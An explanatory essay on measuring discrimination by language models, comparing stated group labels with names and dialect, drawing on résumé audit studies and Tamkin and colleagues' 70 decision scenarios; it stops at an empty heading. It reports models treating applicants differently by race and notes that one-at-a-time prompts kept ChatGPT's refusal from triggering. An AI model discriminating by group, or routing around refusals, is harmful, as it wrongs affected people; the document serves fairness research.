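# Measuring discrimination by language models when a person's group is stated and when it is signaled by a name, a dialect or other context

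## Two ways a model can learn a person's group

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Employers, lenders and hospitals can use one to decide whom to interview, whose loan to approve or which patient to see first. The model discriminates if its decision about a person changes with the person's race, gender or other group while everything relevant to the decision stays the same. To measure this, a researcher has to let the model know the person's group, and the way they do so affects the result a good deal.

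In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0, a model from Anthropic, where they worked, whether a firm should offer an applicant a job. The prompt (the text the model reads) describes a 30-year-old accountant with an excellent academic record and glowing references but little experience of the firm's financial systems. One version can open with "a 30-year-old Black male accountant". Another can leave out race and gender and call the applicant Jalen Washington. A third can give only the age and career.

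The words "Black male" are an explicit signal because they state the person's group directly. The name is an implicit signal because a reader can infer the group from it. A dialect, a college or a chat history can also be an implicit signal. A cue is any text, explicit or implicit, that an experimenter inserts to convey a group. Only the version without a cue can show whether a gap between Black and white applicants arises because the model favors one group or because it marks down the other. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) includes such a baseline. Tamkin and colleagues instead compare every group with a 60-year-old white man.

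The two kinds of signal overlap somewhat. Tamkin and colleagues' name version keeps the matching pronouns, so "he" comes close to stating the gender, and both versions give the age as a number. Only race has to be inferred from the name. Papers also disagree about whether names are explicit or implicit cues. *It's How You Ask* (2026) classes them as explicit, in contrast to writing style, while *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) counts a name with a title, such as "Ms. Hernandez", as implicit. Implicit is the better description, because the reader has to infer the group from the name.

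### Why a model is easier to audit than an employer

The standard tool is the correspondence audit, an experiment that submits applications identical except for a cue and compares the decisions. Social scientists have used it on employers and landlords for at least fifty years, most famously in the 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent résumés under distinctively Black and white names. The usual result is a callback gap, the difference in percentage points between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. If employers call back 10% of one group and 7% of another, the gap is 3 points and the second group's rate is 30% lower, two figures that are easy to confuse.

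A human recruiter who receives the same résumé twice under two names will notice, so researchers have to vary the résumés, which makes the comparison less precise. The recruiter's view of one fictitious applicant may also affect how they judge another. A model avoids both problems if it sees each application in a separate request and keeps no memory of the last. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, had ChatGPT score 18 versions of a CV for each of 1,920 vacancies from the Flemish public employment agency. The versions covered nine ethnic groups and two genders, and for any given vacancy only the name differed. All 34,560 judgments took about eight hours. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses the same advantage to build 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for 6,006 real job postings.

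So for a single job posting, the experimenter can see how the model treats an applicant and how it treats the same applicant under a different name. With employers, experimenters can usually make that comparison only as an average over many of them. The experimenter can also repeat the request to the model to find out how much of a difference is due to chance.

Showing applications one at a time can, however, avoid triggering a model's safeguards. ChatGPT refused when Lippens showed it two nearly identical candidates together and told it to judge them by ethnic background. Separate requests gave it no pair to compare, and refusals did not obstruct the audit. Lippens's assumption that recruiters would also submit candidates one by one seems fair, but whether a safeguard is triggered can depend on how an audit presents the candidates. Audits of this kind also don't observe actual hires, where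 a person may overrule the model or rely on it too much.

### Probabilities and log odds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the developer makes these probabilities available, an experimenter can ask a yes-or-no question and record the probability of "yes". Tamkin and colleagues do this, dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This measure shows differences that the answers alone would hide. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for one applicant and 0.7 for another, a model that always gives its more likely answer will accept both, and the callback gap will be zero.

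Researchers often convert such a probability, *p*, into log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and so log odds of 0. Log odds of *x* correspond to a probability of e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*), so log odds of 1 correspond to 2.718 / 3.718, or about 0.73.

A given change in log odds changes a probability less near 0 or 1 than near the middle of the scale. An increase of 1 in log odds raises an applicant's probability of a yes from 0.5 to 0.73, a gain of 23 percentage points, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to about 0.98. When nearly every applicant already has a high probability of a yes, the gap between groups in percentage points can only be small. Tamkin and colleagues use log odds for their discrimination score (a group's advantage or disadvantage relative to a baseline group) so that this ceiling does not hide an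 effect. However, an effect that looks large in log odds may change very few decisions, and converting it into a callback gap requires knowing the starting probability.

### Implicit signals are not implicit bias

This literature mixes up explicit and implicit *signals* with explicit and implicit *bias*. The first distinction is about how the model learns a person's group, and the second is about whether a prejudice is expressed openly or shows only in behavior.

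The second pair of terms, explicit and implicit bias, comes from social psychology. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes explicit bias as attitudes that a person consciously holds and can report, and implicit bias as automatic associations that psychologists measure indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicit bias (2017) gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but may still associate women with the home. Researchers can apply the distinction to a model without settling whether it holds conscious attitudes. For a model, explicit bias is bias in its answers to direct questions about groups, and implicit bias is bias in what it does when the task is nominally about something else.

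A test can reveal implicit bias whether a person's group is stated or only signaled. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, report that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when asked to write "black" or "white" beside each of sixteen words, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. This is evidence of implicit bias, though the task used no names or dialect. In another of their tasks, where both the bias and the signal were implicit, GPT-4 tended to pick Ben for a workshop on management and Julia for one on weddings. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, test for implicit bias with the group stated throughout. A model invents a character from an attribute such as "female" and then decides,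 as that character, whether to evacuate before a possible flood.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) merges the terms. It begins from the psychological distinction between explicit and implicit bias, then uses "explicit bias" for stereotyped answers to prompts that state a group and "implicit bias" for stereotyped answers to prompts that only hint at it, for example by describing someone who prays five times a day. So the paper actually compares two ways of conveying a person's group.

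The wording matters because bias can fall when the signal becomes less direct. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gave a word-association test to the version of Llama 3 70B that Meta had trained further to behave acceptably. The model linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons 91.4% of the time, where 50% would show no preference. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the figure fell to 38.5%. Anyone who took "implicit bias" to mean "bias triggered by names" would have expected it to rise. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the model reading "black" and "white" as colors, whereas the names left little doubt that the subject was race.

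### Why a name might move a decision less than a label

When Tamkin and colleagues stated a person's race and gender, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white. The effect was much smaller when names signaled race. A result like this has three possible explanations, with quite different implications.

**The model often fails to infer the group.** Suppose that a label raises an applicant's log odds by 0.6, and that the model recognizes the group behind one name in three. If the other names have no effect, the average effect of the names will be 0.2. The model seems fairer with names only because it misses the group behind most of them, and the effect is still 0.6 for the applicants whose group it recognizes.

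Evidence on how often models recognize a person's group is mixed. Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess a user's race. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users from a label more than 99% of the time. From a first name, Llama 3.1 identified them about 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the list of names, and GPT-5.2 about 9% to 36%. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on eight older models, and in most cases the answers matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. The studies' designs partly explain the difference. Gaebler and colleagues used first and last names together, chosen from North Carolina voter records because they were especially strong signals of race and gender, while Tonneau and colleagues gave only a first name and let the model answer "Unknown". Neither check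 measured what a model infers when it is making a decision and nobody has asked about race.

**The model infers the group but treats an unstated group differently.** Developers train models not to discriminate, and a model could learn from that training to respond more to the word "Black" than to the fact that an applicant is Black. Tamkin and colleagues speculate that Claude 2.0's preferences may come from training that overgeneralized from prompts meant to counter racism and sexism. If so, a name that signals the group might trigger a weaker form of the same response.

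Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, offer the most direct support. They made models work out a person's group from a logic puzzle instead of reading it from a label, and decisions against that person rose by 4.4 percentage points on average. The increase persisted when the models solved the puzzle correctly, so failed inference cannot explain it. But a logic puzzle is very different from a name on a résumé. Sun and colleagues propose as a mechanism that safeguards engage only when the model internally represents race. In their own experiments, however, names did produce that representation, so their account fits vague cues better than names.

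**The model reacts to something else in the name.** A name may suggest social class, religion, region or foreignness as well as race. These are bundled attributes, meaning things a cue conveys besides the intended group. Vedula and colleagues point out that the name Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. If the effects of bundled attributes offset the effect of race, the name's total effect can be close to zero even though race has a substantial effect on the model's output.

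Tonneau and colleagues, studying dialect instead of names, found a case in which inference seems to have played no part. OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet the dialect shifted its answers more than it shifted those of the other two models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* raises the possibility that an explicit label like "a Hispanic woman" triggers stereotypes more readily than a name does, because training text ties such labels more directly to claims about the group.

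Experiments can distinguish these explanations, though more than one may be true of the same model. If failed inference is the only cause, the label's full effect should return when the analysis includes only names whose group the model recognizes. If the model treats unstated groups differently, the effect should stay small even for those names. If bundled attributes are responsible, two names that the model assigns to the same group should produce different decisions when one sounds richer or more foreign.

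### What real applications contain

Real applications usually include names but seldom state the applicant's group. Gaebler and colleagues obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, but none included self-reported race or gender, so the researchers had to code both by watching the interview videos. The written material did contain names, pronouns, titles and colleges. After the researchers removed all of these, a statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. Shafiei and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine and law, where fairness tests specify "an African American patient", but in real use a patient's identity is often signaled by a name, an accent or a clinical history.

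If an employer tests a screening system with explicit group labels and finds no gap, that result may not hold for real applications, which rarely contain such labels. The same concern applies to any mitigation, meaning a change to the prompt, the training or the model's internals that is meant to reduce discrimination. An instruction to disregard the applicant's race clearly covers the label "Black male", but it is less clear what the model should disregard when the only signal of race is the name "Jalen Washington".

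## The résumé field experiments and what a name conveys

The name tests that researchers run on language models copy a design that economists built to test employers. Before that design became common, researchers used in-person audits. A Black actor and a white actor with matched looks, dress and qualifications applied for the same job, and the researchers compared how far each got in the hiring process. Critics, notably the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, objected that no two actors are alike in everything an employer might notice. The actors also knew the purpose of the study, which could unintentionally affect how they behaved. Paper résumés avoid both problems because researchers can send the same résumé with a Black name to one employer and a white name to the next.

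### The experiments of 2004 and 2022

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They adapted real résumés from job-search websites, sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool, and normally sent each employer two from each pool. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name.

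Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The callback rate was therefore 50% higher for applicants with white names. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so having a white name helped about as much as eight extra years of experience.

No applicant got a callback for 83% of the job advertisements, so most employers' responses gave no evidence of whether they favored either race. About 8.4% of employers favored the white applicants and 3.5% favored the Black ones. A stronger résumé helped white applicants more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%. The rate for Black applicants rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

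Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a Black name and one with a white name, and waited a day or two between pairs to make detection less likely. Companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days.

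People cite three figures for this gap, all from the original paper. The raw difference is 2.0 percentage points, though subtracting the rounded rates gives 2.1. The paper's main figure, also 2.1, comes from a regression that accounts for applicants' other characteristics. Among the 72 companies that received applications in all five rounds of the experiment, the gap was 2.2 points.

| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
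|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Callback rate, white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Callback rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Callback gap | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Extra callbacks for white names | 50% | 9% |
| Gap in log odds | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The 2022 gap is about a third smaller than the earlier one in percentage points and almost three quarters smaller in log odds. The two figures differ because the 2022 applicants had a much higher chance of a callback. Neither shows that discrimination declined over those twenty years, since the 2022 study tested large companies with online portals and the earlier one tested firms that advertised in the *Boston Globe*. Anyone who compares a language model with "the human gap", as researchers who have copied the 2022 design do, therefore has to choose both an experiment and a scale.

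Discrimination also varied a lot between companies. The racial gap had a standard deviation across companies of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points. Some companies favored men and others favored women, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed discrimination in both directions.

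### Choosing the names

Neither experiment told employers an applicant's race outright. American résumés rarely mention race, so a sentence like "I am Black" would look strange, and an employer might react to that rather than to the applicant's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered signaling race through membership in a minority organization, but thought it would convey more than race.

Kline and colleagues faced that problem with sexual orientation, which they signaled by listing a high school LGBTQ club. They gave other applicants a political or academic club to separate the effect of sexual orientation from the effect of belonging to any club. A name is less conspicuous than a club because every application needs one.

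Bertrand and Mullainathan searched the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, 30 people per name, and dropped names that people did not reliably associate with the expected race. These included Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not identify as Black. Nine first names remained for each combination of race and sex. Kline and colleagues reused these and added ten per group from North Carolina speeding tickets, keeping only names for which more than 90% of the holders belonged to one race.

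Bertrand and Mullainathan list this indirectness among the weaknesses of their experiment. Some employers may not notice the name or connect it with race. Black people with such names may also differ from Black people in general, most of whom have names like Anthony or Ashley. In New York State, only 18.9% of Black children born between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that was more common among Black mothers than white ones, according to Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*

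### Clear signals of race are also signals of class

Gaddis, a sociologist, asked 7,881 people online which race they associated with names drawn from the New York birth records. They read Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time when the name stood alone, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically white one. The mother's education made a much larger difference. People recognized as Black 91.8% of the Black names most typical of less educated mothers, but only 59.5% of those most typical of highly educated mothers. In the birth records, about 92% of children named DaQuan and about 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers, but 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

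When employers misread the race a name is meant to signal, an audit measures a smaller gap, just as a test of a language model does when the model fails to infer the group. Gaddis suspects that this explains why three audits of for-profit college degrees, run at about the same time and in many of the same cities, reached different conclusions about racial discrimination. One of them combined generic or white first names with Black surnames and found no racial discrimination.

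A researcher can avoid the misreading by choosing names like DaShawn and Tanisha, but these are the names most strongly associated with poverty. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* (2004), Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt used California birth records to show that the more distinctively Black a child's name was, the poorer the neighborhood and the less educated the parents tended to be. An employer who calls back fewer applicants named Lakisha than applicants named Emily could in principle be prejudiced against the poor but not against Black applicants.

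Fryer and Levitt also found that a distinctively Black name did not predict worse outcomes in adulthood once they took the child's circumstances at birth into account. This seems to conflict with the résumé experiments. One possible explanation they consider is that a name affects only the first screening, since an employer who doesn't want to hire a Black applicant will learn the applicant's race at the interview anyway.

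Bertrand and Mullainathan used their own data to test whether employers were reacting to the social class a name suggests. If they were, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race. Instead, the correlation between callbacks and mothers' education was slightly or moderately negative in all four groups of names, divided by race and sex, though never statistically significant. Latonya, the name with the least educated mothers, got more callbacks than Aisha or Keisha. If employers were worried about a disadvantaged background, a good address might also have helped Black applicants more than white ones, but it did not.

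This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight or nine names, and each male name went on only about 70 résumés. The class difference between the races was also larger among the experiment's names than in the population. Among all girls born in Massachusetts, 83.9% of white babies and 70.2% of Black babies had mothers who had finished high school, a 14-point difference. For the girls' names in the experiment, the figures were 91.7% and 61.0%, a 31-point difference.

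Kline and colleagues ran a better-powered version, with over a thousand applications for each first name on average, and could not reject the hypothesis that names of the same race and sex all had the same effect. They conclude that the names mainly conveyed race and gender. However, comparing Black names with one another cannot detect a class stereotype that applies to all of them equally. An employer who assumes that anyone with a distinctively Black name comes from a poor family will treat DaShawn and Jamal alike.

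Researchers who study the assumption directly have come to different conclusions. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (2017), tested it with an audit that used many aliases, and they defend the practice. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), ran five surveys and found that people infer class from such names as well as race or ethnicity. These findings are compatible, since people may well infer class from a name when a survey asks them to without that inference much affecting whether they answer an email.

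Researchers can measure what names convey before using them in an experiment. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 other characteristics. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated Names Selection*, collected more than 44,000 ratings of 600 names for race, income, education and citizenship. With these ratings, a researcher can pair a Black name and a white name that people associate with the same income and education.

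Matching controls only for the listed characteristics, though, and names can convey others. The sociologist Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age. People were much more likely to think older-sounding names were white than Black, and their guesses about age matched birth records poorly. So two names matched on race, income and education can still suggest applicants of different generations.

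### Information equivalence

Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey described this family of problems in general terms in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they lead readers to different beliefs about the attribute under study but the same beliefs about everything else in the case. In their main example, from international relations, people who read that a country is a democracy also change their beliefs about where it is, so their reluctance to attack it may have little to do with democracy.

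For a résumé, let *Y*(*g*, *b*) be the chance of a callback when the employer believes that the applicant belongs to group *g* and holds other beliefs *b*, for example about class and age. Call the other beliefs that follow from a white name *b*₀ and those that follow from a Black name *b*₁. The effect of the name then splits into two parts:

*Y*(Black, *b*₁) − *Y*(white, *b*₀) = [*Y*(Black, *b*₀) − *Y*(white, *b*₀)] + [*Y*(Black, *b*₁) − *Y*(Black, *b*₀)]

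The first bracket is the effect of the belief about race, and the second is the effect of everything else the name changed. Information equivalence means that *b*₁ equals *b*₀, which makes the second bracket zero. Suppose white applicants have a 10% chance, Black applicants whom the employer believes to be otherwise identical have an 8.5% chance, and applicants with the actual Black names have a 7% chance. Half of the 3-point gap then comes from the other things the names changed. An ordinary audit measures only the 10% and the 7%.

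Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey tried several remedies. Telling people to consider the case in the abstract did not work. Adding details helped balance beliefs about those details and anything closely related to them, but left other beliefs unbalanced. A résumé that lists a degree and a work history therefore helps prevent different assumptions about education and experience, but does less to prevent them about family background or manner.

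Explicit labels have the same problem. Readers drew conclusions about geography from the label "democracy," and an employer who reads "Black" may infer a poor neighborhood, just as one who reads "Lakisha" may.

If the employer infers poverty from the applicant's race, the applicant is rejected because of their race, which economists call statistical discrimination. If the employer infers poverty directly from the name, and would do the same for a white applicant called Cheyenne, the result is not racial discrimination. The equation puts both inferences in the second bracket, so separating them takes further evidence, such as a comparison with white names that are equally associated with poverty.

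### Equal averages, unequal spread

Heckman and Siegelman raised a further objection that applies even when the résumés are identical and the names convey only race. A résumé doesn't show an applicant's full quality, and employers may think that two groups with the same résumé have the same average quality but that quality varies more in one group.

Suppose a particular résumé implies an average quality of 50 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 15 in group B, and that quality follows a normal curve. A demanding employer wants someone above 70. That threshold is two standard deviations above the average for group A, and 2.3% of its applicants exceed it. For group B it is 1.33 standard deviations above the average, and 9.1% exceed it. An employer who calls back the applicants most likely to exceed 70 will favor group B, even without disliking group A or believing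 that its members are worse on average.

If the bar drops to 40, the preference reverses, because 84.1% of group A clears it but only 74.8% of group B does. Group B is more variable, so more of its members are far below the average as well as far above it. The same beliefs therefore produce apparent discrimination against A at a selective employer and against B at an unselective one. An audit can find a gap, miss one or get its direction wrong depending on how well qualified its fictitious applicants are for the jobs.

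David Neumark proposed a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012). It requires résumés of varying quality, and it assumes that a given improvement, such as an extra certificate, adds the same amount to real quality in both groups. When a group's spread is smaller, that improvement equals more standard deviations and so moves more people over the bar. If callbacks respond more weakly to better résumés in one group, that group must therefore have the larger spread. Researchers can then estimate the ratio of the two spreads, remove its effect and see what gap remains.

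A rough calculation with Bertrand and Mullainathan's numbers shows how this works. They also divided résumés into better and worse halves by statistically predicted callback rate. Going from the worse half to the better one raised the white callback rate from 7.18% to 13.60% and the Black rate from 5.37% to 8.60%. On a normal curve, these are shifts of 0.36 and 0.24 standard deviations. If the improvement in real quality was the same for both groups, the spread for Black applicants must have been about 1.5 times as large. Callback rates this low imply a high bar, and a larger spread is an advantage when the bar is high. The unequal spread would then have hidden some of the discrimination. In Neumark's full analysis of the same data, the evidence of discrimination also became stronger after correcting for unequal spread.

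Some results from other studies have not survived the correction. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Judith Rich applied it to ten field experiments. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labor-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

The key assumption of Neumark's method is also open to doubt. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that busy employers may stop reading when they see a Black name. Credentials would then have little effect on those applicants' callbacks even if the spread were the same for both groups, and Neumark's method would lead to the wrong conclusion that the spread differed.

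Discrimination due to unequal spread is not obviously "spurious", either. Kline and colleagues point out that American law prohibits treating applicants differently because of race, whatever the motive. An employer who rejects someone because their racial group seems too predictable, or not predictable enough, has still rejected them because of their race. Heckman and Siegelman's objection is strongest against using a callback gap to measure prejudice, or to predict what would happen at employers with a different hiring bar.

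### Can race be a cause?

All of this assumes that "the effect of race" is a sensible quantity to look for, which many statisticians have doubted. In 1986 Paul Holland summed up one view of causation as "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a cause has to be something that could have been different for the same person. A patient who took a drug could have gone without it, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a particular Black applicant to have been white from birth, with the same parents, schooling and career.

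James Greiner and Donald Rubin argue in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011) that a study of discrimination can change the decision-maker's perception of a person's race instead of the race itself. An experimenter can do this by swapping the name on a résumé. The treatment happens when the employer first perceives the applicant's race, so the researcher may hold fixed anything the applicant had done by then, such as finishing college. This makes the résumé study an ordinary experiment, and it fits the legal question of whether this employer treated this applicant differently. But the study doesn't measure the effects of earlier disadvantages, such as worse schools.

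In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow question whether race is a single thing to perceive. They treat it as a collection of elements, including skin color, dialect, names, neighborhood, religion and class. A researcher cannot assign the whole collection, but can often vary one element and measure the effect. This view is useful because it can explain inconsistent results. If a name and a dialect are different elements of race, their effects need not be equal, and neither result has to be an error.

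In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea that a person's race can be removed while everything else about them stays the same. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on makeup to pass as white and discovers how white people treat one another. Kohler-Hausmann argues that "Black" is a racial category because of its social meaning, including its ties to poverty, segregation and suspicion. Without that meaning, only a skin tone or a string of letters remains, and its effect is not the effect of race.

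The validated name list best illustrates Kohler-Hausmann's point. A researcher who pairs Black and white names with the same perceived income has decided that class is a confounder, while one who uses typical Black and white names has decided that class is part of what employers respond to when they respond to race. Researchers cannot tell from the data which choice is right, because that requires a theory of what race is and what makes discrimination wrong.

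Kohler-Hausmann seems right that the choice of comparison involves a moral judgment, which is a reason to state the comparison openly. This does not invalidate the experiments. Employers called back fewer Lakishas than Emilys with the same résumés, and Greiner and Rubin's account is enough to treat that difference as an effect of the name. The dispute is about what else can be inferred from that effect.

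### What changes when the employer is a language model

Some of these difficulties are much smaller with a language model. An experimenter can put a label in a prompt without arousing suspicion, and so can compare the effect of a label with that of a name. Sample size is also no longer a serious limit, so experimenters can look for differences between individual Black names.

Heckman and Siegelman's problem remains with language models, but researchers can examine it more directly. A model that answers yes or no may well respond to differences it has learned from text in how widely applicants' quality varies within each group, and a test with only strong résumés could then give the opposite result from a test with only weak ones. Researchers have to infer an employer's hiring bar from callbacks, but they can state a stricter or looser bar in a model's prompt and vary the résumés across the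 whole range of quality.

The problem of recognition also applies to language models, but it is more awkward there because the name lists record what people perceive. Gaddis's respondents usually recognized a Black first name on its own, whereas Llama 3.1 seldom did in the test by Tonneau and colleagues. Validating a list with Americans therefore does not validate it for a model. The name in the "Jalen Washington" prompt is a mixed signal even for people, because Gaddis gives Jalen as an example of a first name that they less readily take for Black, while 90% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black.

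A name also conveys class, age and region to a language model, along with the group being studied, because the model learns from text by people who connect names with those attributes. Researchers can at least ask the model what it associates with each name.

The causal dispute also changes when the decision-maker is a language model. Greiner and Rubin's solution depends on a moment when the decision-maker perceives race. African American English shifted OLMo-2's answers even though the model never identified the user as Black, so there was no sign of such a moment. Sen and Wasow can describe that result as the effect of dialect, one stick in the bundle that makes up race. On Greiner and Rubin's account it is an effect of dialect, and whether it is also an effect of perceived race depends on what the model represents internally when it isn't asked the user's race.

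## Seventy yes-or-no decisions: stated groups compared with names

In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, once with the person's race and gender stated and once with names instead. Other researchers have since corrected the scenarios, translated them and run them on newer models, so the paper is the natural starting point for comparing the two kinds of signal. But its results are not evidence about current models, because Anthropic has long since replaced Claude 2.0.

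### The scenarios

Tamkin and colleagues wanted to cover decisions that firms and public agencies might one day hand to a language model, including many that nobody had yet automated. They used a language model to help think up the decisions and write the prompts. The decisions range from grave ones, such as whether a patient should get a kidney transplant or a prisoner should get parole, to less serious ones, such as whether a shop should refund a customer or whether someone should go on a date. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) lists 18 of the decisions under business, 17 under government and law, 11 under finance and 10 under science and technology. The other 14 concern the arts, education and personal life.

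Each scenario describes a person and gives some reasons for and against a request in about 120 words, and ends with a yes-or-no question. "Yes" is always meant to be the good outcome for the person. Otherwise, a higher probability of "yes" would mean favorable treatment in one scenario and unfavorable treatment in another, and an average over all 70 would mean very little.

The explicit version states a race (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Native American), a gender (male, female or non-binary) and an age (from 20 to 100 in steps of ten). That makes 5 × 3 × 9 = 135 profiles per scenario, and 70 × 135 = 9,450 prompts across the 70 scenarios.

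The other version replaces the words for race and gender with a name but still gives the age as a number, so age serves as a control. If the effect of age changes between the two versions, something besides the switch from labels to names must be responsible.

### What the human check missed

Tamkin and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of the scenarios. Huijzer and Chen report that there were 405 raters, but Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that the raters saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios. Christian and Mazor also audited the explicit prompts themselves and found many faults.

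In two scenarios, "yes" is the bad outcome for the person. One asks whether a company should block a person's future calls, and the other asks whether a company should permanently suspend someone's account. These probably had little effect on the results, because if a model favored some group equally in all 70 scenarios, two reversed questions would lower the group's average score by about 6%. A third scenario gives the stated gender to a therapist and the stated race to the patient, so it can't properly measure how the model treats either one.

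The wording is a bigger problem, because the language model wrote the variants one by one and did not keep the rest of the text fixed. Christian and Mazor sorted the 9,450 prompts into 1,890 sets whose prompts should have differed only in race, and removed the race words. In 91% of the sets, the remaining texts did not match. Many of the differences are typing errors, but some could easily affect a decision. In a scenario about joining the military, the prompts describe the 60-year-old white woman as "elderly" and the 60-year-old Black woman as "young". A model that approves young recruits more often will then appear to favor Black women even if race has no effect on its decisions, in which case the bias would come from the model that wrote the prompts.

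The audit does not estimate how far such differences moved Claude 2.0's scores. Christian and Mazor rebuilt 65 of the scenarios from fixed templates, changing only race, gender and the grammar that goes with them. Two other models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5, still favored Black people. So a preference of this kind can appear without sloppy wording, though this doesn't show how large it was in Claude 2.0. Christian and Mazor examined only the explicit prompts. If the texts with names contain different errors, those errors could explain part of the contrast between labels and names.

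### How the discrimination score works

Suppose that, for one prompt, Claude 2.0 gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" a probability of 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other ways to begin an answer. Tamkin and colleagues discard the remainder and rescale:

*p* = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80

They then take the log odds, ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Rescaling doesn't change this figure, because 0.60 / 0.15 is also 4, but it lets the researchers convert the result back into the probability of a yes.

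With one such number for every prompt, they fit a mixed-effects regression:

*y* = *Xβ* + *Zu* + *ε*

Here *y* is the column of log odds. *X* records the race, gender and age in each prompt, and *β* contains their effects across all the scenarios. *Z* records which scenario each prompt belongs to, and *u* contains the adjustments for individual scenarios. *ε* is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

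The adjustments are needed because the scenarios differ far more from one another than the people in them do. A model might approve nearly every refund and refuse nearly every parole, and without *u* those differences would obscure the differences between groups. Statisticians call the effects in *β* fixed, because each is a single quantity to estimate. They call those in *u* random, because the regression treats the 70 scenarios as a sample from a larger population of possible decisions and assumes that their adjustments vary around zero. This suits the study's purpose, which is to learn about such decisions in general.

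The discrimination score of a group is its coefficient in *β*, measured against a white 60-year-old man. If the coefficient for "Black" is 0.3, the log odds for a Black 60-year-old man are 0.3 higher than for a white one in an average scenario. The baseline is arbitrary, and the same data would give white men a score of −0.3 if Black men were the baseline.

Because the score is a difference in log odds, the change in probability it represents depends on the starting point. A score of 1.0 corresponds to a rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.80 (log odds of 1.39) to about 0.92 (log odds of 2.39).

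Tamkin and colleagues used log odds instead of raw probabilities because an average of differences in probability would mostly reflect the scenarios in which the model was undecided. Log odds weight the scenarios more equally. The drawback is that a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.67.

### What Claude 2.0 did

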